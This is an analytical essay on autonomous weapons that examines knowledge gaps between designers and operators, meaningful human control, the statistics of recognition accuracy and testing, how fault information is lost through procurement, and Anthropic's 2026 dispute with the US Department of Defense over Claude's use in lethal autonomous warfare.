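# Knowledge gaps between designers and operators of autonomous weapons, and meaningful human control

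## Autonomous weapons, the people who build and use them, and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Suppose a company has built a small aircraft that circles over an area, searches for armoured vehicles and dives into the first it finds. The engineers trained its recognition software on footage of dry, open country. During trials they noticed that on snowy ground the software began to score tractors like tanks. They recorded this in a test report, which stayed with the company. A year later, a commander in another country has the weapon ready to launch. An enemy column is somewhere in a valley full of farms, and there is fresh snow on the ground. Her handbook gives the weapon's range, endurance and average hit rate. She has to decide whether to launch it without knowing that it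 may mistake tractors for tanks in the snow.

The invented case illustrates an ordinary problem. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group ARI, claims that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident and wrong outputs in another, and that operators can't be counted on to notice. "Will" is probably too strong, since some changes of environment do no harm. The argument here only needs the more modest point in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that reliability depends on where and in what conditions a force uses a weapon. A system with a poor average may do better than its rivals in one setting, so the commander can infer rather little from an average hit rate about how a weapon will perform in her valley.

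The designers of an autonomous weapon are the people who specify, program, train, build and update it. Its users are the commander who decides on the attack and the operator who sets up, activates and, where possible, supervises the weapon. Designers know things about the weapon's behaviour that users do not, while users know things about the battlefield that designers could not have known, such as the farms and this morning's snow. A knowledge gap is any such difference that is relevant to how the weapon will behave in use.

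### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments define these weapons by what they do. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, uses almost the same words as the definition above. States are negotiating the other important text in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there keeps a running draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Some delegations worried that the extra verb, "identify", would narrow the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report,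 Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair responded by adding a clause saying that a weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

In September 2026, it was still unsettled how much a human can choose in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair answered by distinguishing a specific group of targets that the planners have determined, such as one formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A weapon sent to find tanks counts as autonomous under this distinction. He also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended it to do, so a weapon with an autonomous mode would seem to count even while its crew keeps that mode switched off.

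In practice, the person who launches the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, according to an account of the talks by A News, a Turkish outlet.

That separates it from the armed drones of the past two decades. As Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out, a human flies those from a distance, the machine automates little, and no weapon fires unless a person decides that it should. Software that only recommends targets is a different thing again, and easier to confuse with an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that helps here:

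1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override or abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

A remotely piloted drone is normally at level 1 and recommendation software at levels 2 and 3. Autonomous weapons, as the term is used here, are at levels 4 and 5. The border between levels 3 and 4 is less clear in practice than in theory, because a person with a few seconds to approve a machine's choice may contribute very little to the decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier research for the concern that time pressure and complexity can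 make oversight "more formal than meaningful".

Weapons on or near this border have existed for years. The least controversial are air defences against incoming rockets and shells, such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which Amoroso and Tamburrini place at level 4. A second type is the robot sentry, such as the Samsung SGR-A1, which South Korea deployed along the demilitarised zone. Amoroso and Tamburrini want level 3 as a minimum for these weapons, so that a human can check whether the person in view is surrendering or wounded. A third type is the loitering weapon, which searches an area for a sustained period and attacks what it finds. This type troubles them most, because the conditions that justified the launch can change while the weapon is still searching. The invented weapon above belongs to this type. Not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, and for many real attacks the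 public record does not establish how much a human was involved in choosing the target.

### From specification to update

Many people passed on information about the snow problem, or failed to, before the commander made a decision. The route such information takes differs between countries. Most of the examples here are American because the American rules are among the most detailed publicly available.

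An armed service or defence ministry first specifies the weapon's targets, the terrain it will operate in, how long it will operate, and what part is left to the operator. Under Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons that fall under its special review need the approval of three senior officials before formal development starts. The directive sets conditions on autonomous weapons. An article on myths about the directive in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, stresses that it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

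Engineers then develop the weapon, choosing the kind of software, the data they train it on, the limits within which it may act and how it responds to situations they did not foresee. They also design the operator's screen, so they decide how to present information long before the weapon is used in war. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that an operator may react differently to "95 percent probability that the target is an enemy" than to a display that stresses the 5 percent chance that it is not.

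Testers decide what conditions to test the weapon under and whether the results are good enough. The US directive calls for testing in realistic environments and against adversaries who adapt. The weapon should finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it should break off or request further input from the operator.

Lawyers then review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, a process called a weapons review. The United States has not joined the Protocol but still reviews its weapons, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how. Each military service has a department that conducts the reviews. The reviewer considers whether the weapon needs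 legal restrictions on its use, special training or its own rules of engagement. If a weapon fails, the reviewer can list corrections that would let it pass on a second attempt. A reviewer who had read the company's test report could have barred the invented weapon from snow-covered ground.

Purchasing officials decide whether to buy a weapon, how many to buy, and what documents and data the seller must supply with it. In the United States, the systems under special review need a second senior approval before they reach the troops, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Instructors and doctrine writers then decide what commanders and operators will learn about the weapon and how many hours the training will take.

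Deployment involves at least two decisions, which Trabucco rightly separates. First, a commander or campaign planner decides whether to use an autonomous weapon in a given environment at all. Using one on the open sea or in empty desert poses far less risk to civilians than using one in a city. Then someone decides the area, duration and kinds of target for a particular attack, and an operator enters the settings, activates the weapon and, if the design allows, monitors it and can call off the attack.

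After that the weapon changes, either because designers send new software or because its own learning alters its behaviour. Directive 3000.09 calls for new testing after a change in the system's operating state, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 calls on states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Whoever judges which changes are significant is likely to be closer to the designers than to the users.

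Trabucco gives a scenario in which the length of this chain matters. An armed drone finds enemy fighters in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With one second left, the drone fires while the operator is still thinking, and six noncombatants die. In the scenario, the public then argues about whether the operator had control, while hardly anyone asks about the planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas or the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour.

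Whoever decides on an attack must respect international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Three of its rules make up most of what is called targeting law here:

- **Distinction.** An attacker must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military side.
- **Proportionality.** An attacker must not go ahead if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
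- **Precautions.** Those who plan and carry out attacks must take feasible steps to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

What these rules require a commander to know about her weapon is a harder matter, and a later section takes it up.

### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the phrase arose from fear of weapons that could operate across a wide area for long periods without recourse to a human supervisor. Trabucco summarises its original content as three demands. The people responsible for an attack should have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system suggests an object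 as a target. A human operator should start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack should answer for the outcome.

Three years later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva delegates. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Moyes was then managing partner of Article 36, so it is telling that the paper treats "meaningful" as a placeholder, used mainly to signal that the parties still have to work out the content together.

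That openness helps explain why governments were much more receptive to meaningful human control than they had been to calls for a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the concept was easy to understand, that its "constructive ambiguity" let governments with different positions share it, and that it spared them the intractable argument over the line between automation and autonomy. It was already a major theme at the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre report that many supporters of a ban backed it for nearly the opposite reason: they thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet the standard. Support from both camps has not settled much of their disagreement. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that the concept had gained more traction than any competitor but that there was no agreement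 on its meaning, and Amoroso and Tamburrini called it an empty box.

Part of the disagreement is about what the phrase "meaningful human control" adds to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. One treats human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law. The other, maximalist school treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that could satisfy every existing rule would still be unlawful if humans lacked meaningful control of it. There are also military objections to the phrase. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their capability in order to satisfy a control requirement, and that "command" is the better term.

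The American wording is slightly older. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, and the January 2023 version keeps its central requirement that designers build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The differences from "meaningful human control" matter. According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. "Judgment" covers broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control, so a commander who thinks carefully and then releases a level 5 weapon can satisfy the directive. Article 36, by contrast, asked for control over individual attacks.

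"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is the Geneva compromise, combining the American "appropriate" and "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". The November 2024 draft used a version with the nouns reversed, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft partly specifies what the phrase requires. States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit its targets, duration, area and number of engagements so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and be able to deactivate it in time. How directly a human must act remained unresolved. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during the 2025 session the chair asked delegations whether the term allows for control that a person exercises only before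 the system selects a target. By then, the label had become secondary for campaigners. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two formulas as interchangeable and focuses on how the text defines them.

Delegates in Geneva still argue over word order. The non-binding text that the group adopted in September 2026 uses the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. In November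 the treaty's review conference gave the experts another two years.

The rival wordings differ less on what users should understand than their adjectives suggest. Horowitz and Scharre ask that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Roff and Moyes ask that the user understand both the technology and the setting. Jonathan Kwik, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), goes furthest and bases control "first and foremost" on knowledge of the weapon system. The US directive is flexible about judgment, but it requires training and doctrine that enable commanders and operators to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. The December 2025 draft calls for the same understanding through testing, guidance and training, but it uses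 "should" rather than making this a requirement.

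## What designers know, what operators need to know, and what neither knows

Under all the rival formulas for human control, users should understand their weapon, but none specifies exactly what they should understand. In the example of the invented weapon over the snowy valley, suppose that the recogniser, the software that decides whether an object is a tank, detected 95% of the tanks in trials and wrongly flagged 2% of other objects as tanks.

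| What there is to know | In the valley | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon works inside | The recogniser's structure, training footage and settings | Designers, and only in part |
| Measured performance | 95% of tanks detected, 2% of other objects wrongly flagged | Testers and designers |
| Test conditions | Dry, open country | Testers and designers |
| Known failures | Tractors score like tanks on snow | Whoever saw the trials |
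| Place and time of use | Farms, fresh snow, an enemy column somewhere | The commander and her intelligence staff |

The commander can find out about the farms and the snow, but she depends on other people for the rest. Jonathan Kwik points out in the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024) that a weapon's reliability and legal review are already settled by the time she receives it. She needs her state to supply accuracy figures, training and a statement of the conditions the designers built the weapon for, and the state relies on her to judge whether those conditions hold today.

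What designers and operators each know can change over time. A unit that has flown the weapon for six months may have seen failures that no tester saw and that the designers don't know about. Designers may also have gaps in their knowledge of their own product. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper, notes that AI-powered weapons use models that others first developed for civilian purposes. A company that builds on such a model may know little about what went into it.

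### Knowledge gaps and shared ignorance

The commander's trouble with the snow is a knowledge gap that one sentence in her handbook would close. If nobody had ever flown the weapon over snow, nobody would know about the tractors, and no handbook could include the warning. People often confuse the two problems, perhaps because the result for the farmer is the same. But better communication can only close the gap if someone already knows about the danger. If neither designers nor operators know, someone has to discover it first.

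Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives a similar pair of cases. If testing shows that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes several clustered radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

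*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), research for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes failures of this sort as inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In UNIDIR's press release (2021), Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems right for a particular failure but too strong for a type of failure. Engineers who have never thought of radiators can still foresee that an infrared sensor will detect warm objects that were absent from its training data.

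Even when designers don't know how a weapon will behave in some conditions, they can tell operators that they haven't tested it there. If a commander learns that a weapon has never been flown over snow, she still can't predict what it will do in a snowy valley, but she may know enough to choose another weapon.

Testing also turns shared ignorance into a knowledge gap. When testers discover the snow problem, the designers know about it, but users don't until someone tells them. A programme that tests thoroughly and writes poor manuals could therefore have wider knowledge gaps than one that hardly tests at all, though it would still be the better programme.

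### What "98% accurate" means in the valley

Some knowledge gaps survive even when the designers pass on a true figure. Suppose the company tested its recogniser on a range where half the objects were targets, and now sells it as "98% accurate" because 98% of its detections there were correct. In the valley only 2% of the objects are tanks. The rest are tractors, lorries, sheds and so on. For 1,000 objects in each place, the arithmetic is as follows:

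| | Test range | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 500 | 20 |
| Targets detected (95%) | 475 | 19 |
| Other objects | 500 | 980 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged (2%) | 10 | 19.6 |
| Share of detections that are correct | 98% | 49% |

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of detections that are correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The recogniser has the same detection and false-alarm rates in the valley as on the range, but the valley has far fewer tanks and many more objects that could be mistaken for them. The weapon dives into the first object it flags, so if it meets the objects in random order, it will hit something other than a tank slightly more than half the time.

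The accuracy figure is still a poor guide if it means the share of all objects judged correctly. In the valley, the recogniser judges about 98% of objects correctly (about 19 of the tanks and 960 of the other objects), but a recogniser that never flagged anything would also score 98%.

An operator who is told only "98%" cannot correct for any of this. She needs the detection rate and the false-flag rate separately, but the 98% combines them in proportions set by the mix of objects on the company's test range. The designers can't make the correction for her, because they don't know what is in the valley. Often she will have only a rough estimate of that herself, so she and the designers share part of the uncertainty.

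With the two rates, though, she could work out how reliable the weapon would be in a particular area. If intelligence let her confine it to a stretch of road with 20 tanks and 80 other objects, about 92% of its detections would be correct. The designers could also set the recogniser to flag fewer objects. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that states acting in good faith will accept more missed targets in return for fewer false alarms. But for 98% of detections in the valley to be correct again at the same detection rate, the designers would have to cut wrong flags from 1 in 50 objects to about 1 in 2,500.

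All of this assumes the 2% holds in snow. If snow raises it to 10%, only about 16% of the detections in the valley are correct.

### What a clean test record shows

Testers estimate failure rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose they run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

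Three hundred trials without a failure support a bound of just under 1% on the failure rate, which still allows nearly ten failures in a thousand launches. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 passes over the same six tanks on one cloudless afternoon hardly are. The most serious limit is that the bound holds only for the conditions tested, so 300 clean trials over dry ground are poor evidence about snow. To get the same assurance for every combination of ten either-or conditions, such as snow or no snow, smoke or no smoke, and daylight or dusk, designers would need 300 trials for each of 1,024 combinations, or 307,200 in total. Simulation can make trials cheaper, but a simulator varies only the conditions its programmers thought to vary.

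### Why learned recognition leaves more unknown

Older autonomous weapons have a milder version of this problem. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals from radar stations and jammers, and the close-in guns that defend ships select targets mainly by the speed and heading of approaching objects. Wood notes that most such weapons do not use AI to select targets. An engineer can read the targeting rule, work out which objects would satisfy it, and focus on those.

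A recogniser that learns from examples has no such readable rule. What it has learned is spread across a very large number of numerical values, and even its engineers may be unable to trace how a particular image led to a particular answer. This opacity is known as the "black box" problem. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* divides it into deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how the model works and how people think. The first two are knowledge gaps, at least in principle, because somebody understands the system, but the mismatch affects the designers too.

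Tools for looking inside a model have their own problems. Wood describes software that marked the parts of a dog photograph that a model had relied on. The marks for "Siberian husky" looked very similar to those for "transverse flute". An engineer with those two pictures would know which parts of the photograph the model had relied on, but very little about why it had reached its answer.

Good test results reveal less about a system when its workings are opaque. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good results are enough when a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. The hypothetical tank recogniser might have learned that tanks are dark shapes on pale, dusty ground. It would pass every trial on the range, but in snow it would flag every dark tractor as a possible tank.

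The variety of possible inputs makes this worse. Kwik gives snow, an innocent-looking turtle and the reflection from a stained-glass window as examples of things that can disrupt a normally reliable weapon. No dataset covers all such things, and a tester who doesn't know what the model relies on can't easily tell which variations to try. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system misperform, and to test for all of them. If Kwik is right, they can list types of cause, such as hacking or corrupted software, but not every sight that could disrupt the system.

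Field conditions then differ from the training data. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, identify the most common data problems as incomplete, poor-quality or false data, and differences between development and deployment data. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the quality, availability and biases of data as a source of unpredictable and potentially harmful results. Some errors are visible before a weapon is deployed. Popular Science describes a video demonstration from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company claimed that his algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

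The enemy also has a reason to look for whatever the testers missed. In one experiment that Popular Science recounts, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. In another, a paper label with "iPod" on it was enough to make a recognition program identify an apple as an iPod. These experiments show that an attacker may need very little equipment, but they were done in peacetime on civilian systems, so they don't show how often such methods would work against a weapon.

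Other machines can also cause a weapon to behave unexpectedly. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, within one complex system or between several, can produce unintended feedback loops, and they think systems that rely on machine learning may be more prone to such interactions. Testing each weapon alone would not show how several behave together.

### Predictability and understandability

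Much of this debate uses the terms predictability and understandability, which are easy to confuse. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) summarises the common demand that AI should do what people expect (predictability) and for intelligible reasons (understandability). A weapon can have one without the other. An opaque recogniser may behave very consistently, while a weapon that follows a simple rule may do surprising things in a crowded place.

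Even a very reliable system can be unpredictable. Wood quotes an example from the same study, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know exactly what the drone will do inside, because nobody knows what it will meet there. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable in the same way because their surroundings trigger the attack, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In their view, the law requires the user to have enough control to be reasonably certain of the effects and to limit them.

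Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He argues that the important question is whether one can predict what a system will do given various inputs. That is a better question, and it is fairly easy to answer for a missile that reacts to radar signals. It is much harder to answer for a recogniser trained on data, because one first has to know which differences between inputs affect its output. A commander could predict how her weapon would behave in snow if someone had told her that snow matters, but she would not think to ask about stained glass.

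How predictable a weapon is also depends on who is predicting. Spazian and colleagues stress that neither quality is static or universally measurable, since both vary with the surroundings and with the person's capacity to understand the system. A test engineer might find the behaviour over snow quite predictable while the commander finds it baffling. Deciding whether a weapon is "predictable enough" also requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks this judgement is probably subjective and varies with military objectives, and she doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent much harm. She argues that some of the worst harm to civilians from AI in current conflicts came from limited systems that did exactly what people had planned.

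### Does an operator need to know how the weapon works?

Conroy's earlier and more philosophical paper, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), was published under the name Devitt. It starts from a 2018 report in which the Geneva experts noted that an operator would need to know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that they suit the environment, and have sufficient and reliable information to decide lawfully. Devitt takes meaningful human control to require that operators know that a system is reliable and appropriate to its context. But it is unclear how anyone can know this about a machine whose decisions its own makers can't explain.

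Her answer draws on reliabilism, the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain why the process works. She compares such beliefs to thermometer readings, which other people can check from the outside. People can likewise test an opaque system and come to trust it without fully understanding how it reaches any one decision.

Success alone is not enough, because it may be luck. If a gust of wind carries a skilled archer's arrow to the bullseye, the archer has not hit it through skill. Devitt wants people in control of these weapons to have knowledge that is "safe, not lucky" and valid for the context. She also discusses a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, part of which asks whether a person would still hold a belief if it were false. The commander in the valley would still believe in the weapon if it were useless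 in snow, because her handbook would contain the same average hit rate. So even if the weapon does work there, she doesn't know that it does.

Reliabilism has a familiar weakness called the generality problem. How reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. The software may be good at "recognising vehicles" but bad at "recognising vehicles on snowy farmland". Devitt insists on context, which favours the narrower description, but somebody still has to know which features of the context to include. With learned recognition, designers and users may both lack that knowledge.

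Many soldiers would object that this asks too much. Armies have always issued weapons that the troops did not fully understand, and few people who fire a guided missile could explain how its guidance works. Wood makes a version of this argument, saying that training should teach soldiers when a weapon will and won't work, which they can know without designing or repairing it. Explanations mainly help the people who build and fix the system. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody will be reading the explanations it produces in flight.

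The objection succeeds against anyone who wants operators to understand the inside of a neural network. But operators still need to know the conditions in which the weapon fails, which Wood himself makes central. With older weapons, common sense and experience supplied much of that knowledge. Kwik notes that a reasonably experienced commander can see without special training when a rocket launcher would put civilians at undue risk, but no amount of practical experience would teach her why a reflection from stained glass makes a reliable autonomous weapon glitch. Someone has to give her that information, though perhaps nobody has it.

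Wood proposes that a soldier become closely familiar with one particular system, ideally by training with it. This should help with failures that are fairly common. But operators face the same statistical limits as testers. After watching 50 flawless flights, an operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6% in the conditions of those flights.

Conroy later seems to expect commanders to know more than a thermometer reader needs to. She argues that they must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be morally and legally responsible for deploying it, but she does not say how much is enough. A sensible reading is that they need to know whatever about how it works would change their decision. For example, a commander who knows that the recogniser relies on contrast with the ground can work out that snow may be a problem, even if nobody tested it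 over snow.

Another reply to the demand for understanding is that human soldiers are opaque too. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, cites an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, yet they said they chose it because of the box or because their mothers used it. Boothby responds to the comparison with humans by arguing that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, which may not be possible with AI. Kovite's evidence weakens this argument because people can sincerely give wrong explanations for their own decisions.

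A stronger answer is that human errors are easier for other humans to anticipate. Kovite recounts a case from Afghanistan in 2011, when US soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers thought they were men building a fighting position, at least one of them armed. They had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week. An officer can imagine how people in that state come to see weapons everywhere, and can insist on a second look. She has no comparable sense of how a recogniser will classify a tractor in the snow. Devitt also points to a difference of scale, since a fault in the software could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

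## How information is lost or withheld between development and use

In the invented case, the report describing the snow problem never left the company. That is the simplest way a commander can be left uninformed, but the detail about the tractors could have been lost even if everyone had shared information in good faith.

### From the test log to the commander

Suppose the engineers showed the recogniser 2,000 objects that were not tanks. Fifty were farm vehicles on snow, and it flagged five of them (10%) as tanks. It also flagged 39 of the other 1,950 objects (2%). The record might then change as follows:

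| Stage | What remains of the snow problem |
|---|---|
| Test log | Five of 50 farm vehicles on snow flagged as tanks, with the images |
| Test report | 2.2% of objects wrongly flagged, "some loss of performance in winter conditions", details in an annex |
| Purchasing office | Error rate within the contract's 3% limit, winter remark in the summary |
| Weapons review | Suitable for use in open country |
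| Manual | "Performance may degrade in adverse weather" |
| Training course | One slide on weather, then a week of flying over a dry range |
| Commander | Rarely wrong, except perhaps in bad weather |

The test report loses information largely through averaging. Five errors barely change a rate calculated over 2,000 objects, and the contract sets a limit only for the overall rate. The engineer who puts the snow result in an annex may also doubt that it is meaningful. A recogniser with a true error rate of 2% would make five or more errors on 50 objects only about once in 300 tries. But if she sorts her results into 30 conditions with 50 objects each, there is roughly a 9% chance that at least one will look that bad by luck. She can reasonably write that the result "needs more testing", but that note is easily left out of a summary.

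The purchasing office receives the documents listed in the contract. If the contract asks only for a certificate and a summary, the annex can go unsent without anyone refusing to send it. *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) describes four layers of human control around an autonomous weapon: political, procurement, technical and tactical. The tractor problem arises in the technical layer, where designers decide how the weapon recognises targets, and it matters in the tactical layer, where users decide on attacks. In this example, information about the problem has to pass through procurement, where officials mainly want to know whether the weapon meets its requirements.

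The weapons reviewer then assesses the use described in the file. A restriction to open country still allows use in snow-covered fields, though it sounds cautious. The manual's author has one page for all the weapon's limitations and changes "winter conditions" to "adverse weather". The sky is clear on the morning of the attack, so the commander has no reason to think the warning applies. The instructors could have corrected this, but their range has no snow and they have never seen the annex.

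This route is a reconstruction. No public document seems to trace one known fault of an AI-based weapon all the way from log to operator. Investigations of the Patriot air-defence system, which a later section examines, cover parts of such a route.

### Reasons to withhold

A company may treat its training data and test logs as trade secrets because they would help a rival copy the recogniser. A defence ministry's access to them depends on its data rights, which are its contractual rights to receive, use and share technical data and software. A ministry can own a weapon without having the right to see its logs, or the right to let another company examine them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the US Department of Defense once had a coherent strategy for acquiring data rights in military AI and now has a conflicted one, even though it needs to be able to modify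 and upgrade its systems. Türkiye has also raised proprietary technology in the Geneva talks, as a later section describes. There seems to be no publicly documented case in which a trade-secret claim kept a known fault from an autonomous weapon's operator, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a successful claim would leave few traces.

Classification can remove information even when the company has handed everything over. If the test report is secret and the manual has to travel with every unit, the manual must omit what the report contains or describe it only vaguely. The documented cases involve information withheld from the public more than from operators. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which summarises an article in Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon blocked publication of an auditors' report on the F-35 fighter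 by marking it "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts distribution without making a document formally secret.

In 2026 the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges how well new weapons perform, removed its annual reports from its public website, where they had been available for years. Readers now need an access card issued by the department, although the law obliges the office to publish the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, objected that public reports help get critical deficiencies fixed before they injure or kill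 service members.

An exporting state has a further reason to withhold information, since the customer may later become an enemy or lose a weapon to one. The exporter could sell a version with fewer functions and a less detailed manual, though no public document seems to confirm that this has happened with an autonomous weapon. Even an exporter that shares its test results can mislead the customer if those results are for its own version and the export version runs different software.

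The wish to make a sale can also keep companies from being open about a system's limits. The video demonstration described earlier, in which an algorithm marked a tree and a pedestrian as targets, shows a company claiming more than its product could do, though it doesn't show that the company knew about the fault and hid it. Officials who have backed a programme may not want bad results either. Lebanon24's summary notes that DOT&E's reports often embarrassed both arms companies and the military bodies that wanted weapons in service quickly.

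### A developer's warning: Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave the US military unfavourable information about its own product, the large language model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked for a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

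Anthropic argued that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it did not object to such weapons in principle. The most detailed public account of its argument is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to the Department of War that his proposals came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing its military expertise. He then said publicly, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. In an interview reported by Fortune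 (2026), he referred to the "basic unpredictability" of current models.

This was a real attempt to pass information from designer to user, but its public part contained little. Amodei's statement gives no error rates, test conditions or examples of failure, so a commander could do about as little with "not reliable enough" as with "98% accurate".

The department's replies were mostly about who decides. According to the court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in a meeting that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain defence work. Fortune (2026) reported that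 Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". In these replies, neither official disputed that the models were too unreliable for the job.

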